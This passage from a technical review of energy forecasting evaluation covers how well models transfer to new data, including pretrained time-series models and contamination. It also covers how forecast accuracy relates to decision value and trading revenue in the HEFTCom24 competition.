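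The lasso also had to be adjusted by hand for each dataset, because load in the model can respond differently above and below certain thresholds, which Ziel and Liu picked themselves. These ran from 100 to 225 on the first dataset and from 2,500 to 4,500 on the second, where loads are far larger, so a model fitted to one would produce meaningless forecasts on the other. Dividing load by its average first would remove the difference in scale, but not the differences in climate.

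Two datasets count as separate tests only if they don't cover the same places over the same periods. Besides the overlaps in the New England load data and the Australian wind farms, the 73 British farms may overlap with HEFTCom24. Both use Great Britain's settlement data and have more than three years in common, so a researcher should check whether Hornsea 1 is in both. Even farms that appear only once aren't independent if they are close together, because a weather front that arrives later than forecast will be late at all of them.

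### Pretrained models

Since 2024, several groups have released neural networks pretrained on very large collections of time series from retail, finance, transport, energy and other fields. Such a model can forecast a new series from its recent past without training on that series, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. This is the strongest form of the claim that a fitted model carries over to new data, because the model is supposed to work on any series.

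Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, tested six such models on 54 energy series, including HEFTCom24's wind and solar output, at one, two and three days ahead. Some of the models could also use weather forecasts and calendar information. For most of the weather-dependent series, the weather forecasts came from the latest ECMWF run at least nine hours old. For comparison, they trained random forests and XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, on each series' full history, with the same kinds of input.

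The main measure was the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the series. Its median over all experiments was 0.472 for the pretrained model Chronos-2, 0.474 for TiRex-2, which is also pretrained, 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for the random forest. The median for Chronos-2 was 23% lower than for XGBoost, which was tuned and given weather forecasts, and its lead in the rankings was statistically significant. The ranking by CRPS was the same.

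This is a strong result for someone who has to forecast dozens of different series with little time for each. It is weaker evidence that Chronos-2 would beat a good HEFTCom24 entry, for several reasons:

- The 54 series include car charging, household load, prices and balancing energy. Averaged over all of them, Chronos-2 with weather forecasts was not significantly better than Chronos-2 without them, which would be surprising for day-ahead wind power alone.
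- XGBoost predicted one quarter-hour at a time and used each prediction as an input to the next, so errors could build up over 96 steps or more. GEB's trees predicted each half-hour directly from the weather forecast.
- Obermeier and colleagues tuned the trees on at most 5,000 time steps, about 52 days of quarter-hours, and held back only the last fifth of these to compare settings.
- The models could use output measured right up to the start of the forecast. HEFTCom24's teams received Hornsea 1's output about a week late.
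- The test period for each series was about 47 days. The longer series that Obermeier and colleagues checked showed no notable effect of season, but 47 days is short for one wind farm.

Two other comparisons omit boosted trees, so they can't show whether pretrained models beat boosted trees with good weather inputs. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) compares five pretrained models with neural networks trained from scratch on wind, solar and load in Texas. It also tests the models on sites absent from their training data, which the competitions did not do. But its wind and solar "actuals" are calculated from modelled weather, so the conversion to power is easier to learn than at a real farm. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compares four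 pretrained models with four neural networks trained from scratch on day-ahead load.

#### Could the models have seen the answers?

A pretrained model may have learned from the data that a researcher uses to test it. This form of data leakage is called contamination, and splitting the dataset carefully can't fix it. The GEFCom2014 files have been public for a decade, with copies in several archives. HEFTCom24's outcomes have been public since 2024, before the release of Chronos-2.

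A model's training data can overlap with a test without including the exact test series. Germany's national wind output for March 2024, for example, contains some information about the storms that crossed the North Sea that month. It is unclear whether a model trained on that series can use this information when given Hornsea 1's output, but a researcher can't rule it out without a list of the training data.

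TabPFN-TS, one of the models in the FETS comparison, builds on a model pretrained only on artificial data, so it should not have seen any of the test data. Chronos-2 did significantly better, which could be because it learned useful patterns from real series, saw some of the test data, or has a better design. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

The cleanest test uses outcomes that don't exist yet when the forecasts are made. Obermeier and colleagues describe TS-Arena, a live platform that registers each model's forecasts before the event, with energy as its first main subject. They note that it has no tree models and doesn't let models use weather forecasts. A live comparison of pretrained models and competition-style trees, given the same weather forecasts, would answer the question directly. It would be easy to run for British wind and New England load, because outcomes for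 both are published regularly.

### A checklist for a fair transfer test

1. Say which claim the test is about. To test a recipe, refit the model in each place. To test a fitted model, freeze it and move it. To test a ranking, run every method in every place.
2. Choose the new regions and years before running anything, and report all of them, including those where the method lost.
3. Check the datasets for shared places, dates and weather, and treat overlapping ones as a single test.
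4. List the settings that will be tuned again in each place, and give the rival methods the same tuning effort. Treat the length of the training history as one of these settings.
5. Tune only on data from before the test period, with the publication delays that a real forecaster would face.
6. Give every method the same weather files, capacity figures and outage notices, as they stood when the forecast was due.
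7. When testing a frozen model, also run a version refitted to local data and a simple local model. The difference shows what refitting is worth.
8. Test pretrained models on outcomes from after their release, or at least after the end of their training data.
9. Report the skill score for each region and period against the same reference method. Give results with and without hours affected by faults or shutdowns.

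## Measuring what a better forecast is worth

Maintenance crews need hours without wind to work on a turbine. Messner and colleagues compared two forecasts for finding such hours, using the GEFCom2014 farm and the 6,789 test hours from their comparison of loss functions. One was their regression fitted by minimising absolute error, and the other was a crude rule that predicts no output whenever the forecast wind speed at 100 metres is below 3 metres per second.

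| | Regression | Wind-speed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable hours found | 1 | 206 |
| Suitable hours missed | 593 | 388 |
| False alarms | 3 | 305 |
| Hours classified correctly | 91.2% | 89.8% |

The regression was right more often but almost useless to the crew. It approximates the median, which is zero only when the farm is more likely than not to stand still, and that is rarely clear a day ahead. Only 40% of the rule's alarms were right, but that is good enough if a wasted trip costs less than about two-thirds of what a successful one gains.

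Quantile forecasts would have helped here, because a crew that accepts a 40% chance of success can go out whenever the 40% quantile is zero. The crew only needs the forecast to get the chance of no output right, but a forecast can get that wrong and still have a low average pinball loss.

Averaging the loss over nine quantiles amounts to averaging the costs of nine traders, each with a different ratio of shortfall cost to surplus cost. The forecast with the lowest average loss may not be the best one for the trader who needs the 20% quantile.

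Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested how much this matters with two weather models, ECMWF's ensemble and the machine-learned ArchesWeatherGen. The two had similar CRPS for temperature 15 days ahead. When simulated farmers used the forecasts to decide whether to protect crops from frost, ArchesWeatherGen led to costs from 15% lower to 11% higher than ECMWF's ensemble, depending on the temperature at which the crop dies. When a simulated wind farm owner had to promise a level of output and pay for any shortfall, the two models' costs hardly differed. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because promising output uses the whole range of the forecast, as the CRPS does, while frost protection depends on a narrow part of it. They invented the cost functions and used a coarse grid, so the percentages are only illustrative. But their explanation fits the maintenance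 example, and it suggests that ordinary scores should be a fair guide for selling wind power.

### The best bid in HEFTCom24

HEFTCom24's trading track tested this with real prices. Alongside its quantiles, each team chose how much energy to sell in the day-ahead auction for every half-hour. Browell and colleagues calculated the revenue as:

R = xD + (y − x)(S − 0.07(y − x))

Here x is the energy sold in the auction, y is the energy produced (both in MWh), D is the day-ahead price and S is the imbalance price. The first term is the auction income and the second is the imbalance payment.

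The 0.07 represents the team's own effect on the imbalance price. In past data, each extra MWh of shortfall in Great Britain raised the price by about £0.07 on average, so a team that was 100 MWh short paid £7 more for each missing MWh. Without this term, revenue would rise or fall in a straight line with x, and the best bid would always be one of the limits, 0 or 1,800 MWh.

Let s be the price spread, S − D. The formula can then be rearranged:

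R = yD + (y − x)s − 0.07(y − x)²

Selling one more MWh changes the revenue by 0.14(y − x) − s. This is zero at the best bid:

x = y − s/0.14

If the imbalance price is £1 below the day-ahead price, a team earns the most by selling about 7 MWh more than it produces and buying the difference back at the lower price. Any other bid earns less, by £0.07 times the square of its distance in MWh from the best bid. Browell and colleagues print the formula for the best bid correctly but reverse its sign in a later sentence, so readers may want to check their code against an example.

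Teams knew neither y nor s when they bid. Because revenue is quadratic, the bid with the highest expected revenue is E[y] − E[s]/0.14. Apart from the bid limits, it depends only on the mean production and the mean spread, so the trading track did not directly reward accurate 10% or 90% quantiles.

*Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) describes an older shortcut for markets with separate prices for surpluses and shortfalls, like the one in the Hornsea example. The trader works out the right quantile level from long-run average penalties, then fits a quantile regression at that level to get the bid directly.

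### One half-hour with numbers

Suppose a team expects to produce 500 MWh. The day-ahead price is £60, and the imbalance price is equally likely to be £32 or £74. The average imbalance price is £53, so the average spread is −£7 and the best bid is 500 + 7/0.14 = 550 MWh. The portfolio then produces 480 MWh.

| Bid | Revenue if the imbalance price is £32 | Revenue if it is £74 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
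| 480 MWh (exact production) | £28,800 | £28,800 | £28,800 |
| 500 MWh (forecast) | £29,332 | £28,492 | £28,912 |
| 550 MWh (strategic) | £30,417 | £27,477 | £28,947 |

For example, if the team bids 550 MWh and the lower price applies, it earns £33,000 in the auction. It then buys back 70 MWh for £2,583, at £36.90 per MWh (the £32 price plus 0.07 × 70).

The strategic bid earns £35 more on average than bidding the forecast, and it would have earned £175 more if production had been 500 MWh as expected. In either case, the result for a single half-hour is mostly luck, because the strategic bid earns about £1,000 more or £1,000 less than bidding the forecast. Bidding the exact production earns the least on average of the three, so even a perfect production forecast doesn't lead to the best bid unless the team also forecasts prices.

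### What the teams earned

| Team | Pinball loss (MWh) | Place in forecasting | Revenue (£ million) | Place in trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 1 | 88.88 | 1 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 3 | 88.29 | 2 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 4 | 88.18 | 3 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 2 | 88.07 | 4 |
| sukantabasu | 27.04 | 7 | 87.83 | 5 |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 5 | 87.67 | 6 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | 12 | 87.64 | 7 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 6 | 85.71 | 13 |

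Better forecasters generally earned more. Browell and colleagues fitted a straight line to revenue against pinball loss and found that a reduction in loss of 1 MWh (about 4%) was associated with £180,000 more revenue over the three months, or 0.2% of the total (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000).

The fitted line excludes one outlier, LSEG Power Team, and teams with a loss above 31 MWh. Refitting it to the 13 remaining teams in the published results gives the same slope and interval. Including LSEG hardly changes the slope (−0.16), but the interval then runs from about −0.34 to +0.02, which includes zero. The relationship is plausible, but it is statistically significant only without LSEG, which forecast well and traded badly.

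A team that knew its production exactly and bid that amount would have earned £92.0 million, only about £3 million more than SVK. Perfect bids, which also require knowing both prices, would have earned £105.2 million. The £13.2 million difference is the value of knowing the spread, and it implies a typical spread of about £29 per MWh in either direction.

Teams captured very little of that £13.2 million. Only SVK, GEB and Ihubex gained more than £500,000 by bidding something other than their median forecast, and no other team gained more than £150,000. By the slope above, a team would have to improve its forecast by over 10% to gain £500,000.

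Ihubex, a student team that was only 12th in forecasting, predicted prices with several models and used rules of thumb to balance revenue and risk. SVK worked out what the best bid would have been in each past half-hour and trained boosted trees to predict it. GEB (Pu and colleagues) relied on the spread's daily pattern, putting the average spread at each time of day over the previous two months into the formula for the best bid.

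GEB's averaging worked better than more elaborate price forecasts. When Pu and colleagues reran several strategies on the competition period, averaging earned £88.00 million, the best of the standard time-series models they tried earned £87.76 million, copying the previous day's spread earned £87.64 million, and bidding the median earned £87.62 million. The spread depends on errors across the whole British system, so most of its day-to-day variation can't be predicted when bids are due.

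SVK probably needed both forecasting skill and strategy to win. Olauson and colleagues attribute the win mainly to accurate forecasts, but note that SVK earned more than the trend among the other teams suggests. A line fitted to the other 12 teams predicts revenue of about £88.4 million at SVK's pinball loss, £0.5 million less than it earned. Without its strategic gain, SVK would have been roughly level with Rnt.

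Strategic bidding also carried more risk. In their worst 5% of half-hours, SVK lost an average of £4,547 and Ihubex £5,518, compared with £3,431 for quantopia, the organisers' own entry. Quantopia's total revenue was £87.96 million. A company that can't afford large losses might prefer quantopia's bids to SVK's.

### How Rnt came second by bidding its median

Rnt usually bid its median forecast and had a higher pinball loss than UI BUD, yet it earned £0.22 million more. Browell and colleagues suggest that Rnt's forecasts were less correlated with the price spread than those of other teams.

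When most British wind forecasts are too high, the whole system runs short and the imbalance price rises. A team using the same weather models as everyone else is then likely to be short too. If it is 100 MWh short, its own effect on the price costs it £700. It loses another £3,000 if the spread averages £30/MWh, rather than zero, because other wind farms are also short.

Rnt used its own AI weather models, so its errors may have coincided less often with the rest of the market's. Its imbalance was on the profitable side of the spread in 48.9% of half-hours, about two percentage points more than for the other teams that mostly bid their medians. This is weak evidence, because a two-point difference could easily be chance if errors typically last four hours. A stronger test would use the archived bids and prices to measure how closely each team's errors followed the spread.

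If the explanation is right, the value of a forecast depends partly on which forecasts other traders use. The pinball loss can't measure this, because it compares each forecast only with the outcome. Two forecasts with the same loss could be worth different amounts if one is more unusual, and that one would lose its advantage if everyone adopted it.

### How far the trading results carry over

The estimate of £180,000 per MWh comes from one portfolio over three months, and prices alone could change it a lot. In the reruns by Pu and colleagues, bidding the median earned £82.9 million less than perfect bids would have in six months of 2023 (£13.8 million a month) and £16.9 million less in the three months of the competition (£5.6 million a month). Their strategy's gain over bidding the median was 0.43% of revenue in both periods, which suggests that gains expressed as a percentage of revenue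 apply to other periods better than gains in pounds.

HEFTCom24 also simplified the market. It left out intraday trading, which lets real traders correct their positions as newer weather forecasts arrive and so reduces the cost of a poor day-ahead forecast. It assumed that a team's bids had no effect on the day-ahead price, despite the size of the portfolio, and that each MWh of imbalance had the same effect on the imbalance price. The real effect on the imbalance price varies and is hard to predict a day ahead.

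The slope also mixes forecasting skill with trading skill, because teams that forecast well may also trade well. Applying the same bidding rule to every team's archived median forecast would give a cleaner estimate, since only the forecasts would differ. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) uses this design for batteries trading in Europe's intraday market, running one trading policy with several price forecasts that range from reusing the day-ahead price to perfect foresight. HEFTCom24's data would allow the same for wind and solar.

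### When profit is a misleading score

Trading profit can reward a forecaster for reporting a forecast they don't believe. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) examines a rule that many studies use to value price forecasts. A battery owner offers to buy in the hour with the lowest forecast median price and sell in the hour with the highest. The owner also sets price limits, for example the 90% quantile as the most they will pay and the 10% quantile as the least they will accept. In the version the paper analyses, either both trades go through or neither does.

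Suppose the buying price averages £50 and the selling price £100, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10. With a perfect forecast, both trades go through 81% of the time, and the expected profit is £43.70 per MWh, ignoring losses in the battery. Doubling the width of every forecast range loosens the limits, so both trades go through 99% of the time and the expected profit rises to £49.80. Ranking forecasts by this profit would therefore place the one with ranges twice too wide above the perfect one.

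The trading rule causes the problem. Raeth and Ludwig explain that any bounded cost function gives a proper score if the user always takes the action that is best according to the forecast. The fixed limits break this condition, because with an average gap of £50 between the two prices, the owner should nearly always trade. HEFTCom24's formula for the best bid satisfies the condition, so a team that follows it cannot gain on average by misreporting its mean production or mean spread.

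Even with the best action, profit may not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Hirsch and Ziel give the example of a battery that charges for one hour and discharges for one hour. Scheduling it requires knowing only which hours will be cheapest and most expensive, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the other 22 and still lead to the same profit. The same forecast may do very poorly for a battery that needs four hours to charge. Similarly, HEFTCom24's trading formula gives the same bid for two forecasts with the same mean, however different their ranges are.

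### Choosing between pinball loss and money

The pinball loss is the better measure when a forecast will have several users or its use is undecided. It also suits comparisons between forecasting methods, because it doesn't depend on prices or trading skill. Revenue is noisier. SVK lost about £0.98 million in total over its worst 216 half-hours, more than its £0.59 million lead over Rnt, so a few price spikes could have changed their ranking.

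Money is the better measure when the forecast supports one stable decision with known costs, such as selling a particular wind farm's output under fixed market rules. Each forecast should go through the same decision rule, which should choose the best action given that forecast. It helps to report the gain over a simple strategy, such as bidding the median, and the average loss in the worst half-hours.

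A weighted score is a compromise when the decision is fixed but there are too few price data to compare profits reliably. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) describes versions of the CRPS that give more weight to the outcomes that matter most to the user. For example, a maintenance planner could put most of the weight on outputs near zero. The score stays strictly proper as long as every outcome has some weight.

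A company buying forecasts for its trading desk should compare suppliers on both pinball loss and revenue. If the supplier with the lower pinball loss earns less, the company should look at the half-hours that caused the difference. If they are a handful of price spikes, it has reason to trust the pinball loss or extend the trial. If the supplier's errors repeatedly coincide with costly imbalance prices, the lower revenue is probably not due to chance, and combining its forecasts with those from a less widely used weather model may help.
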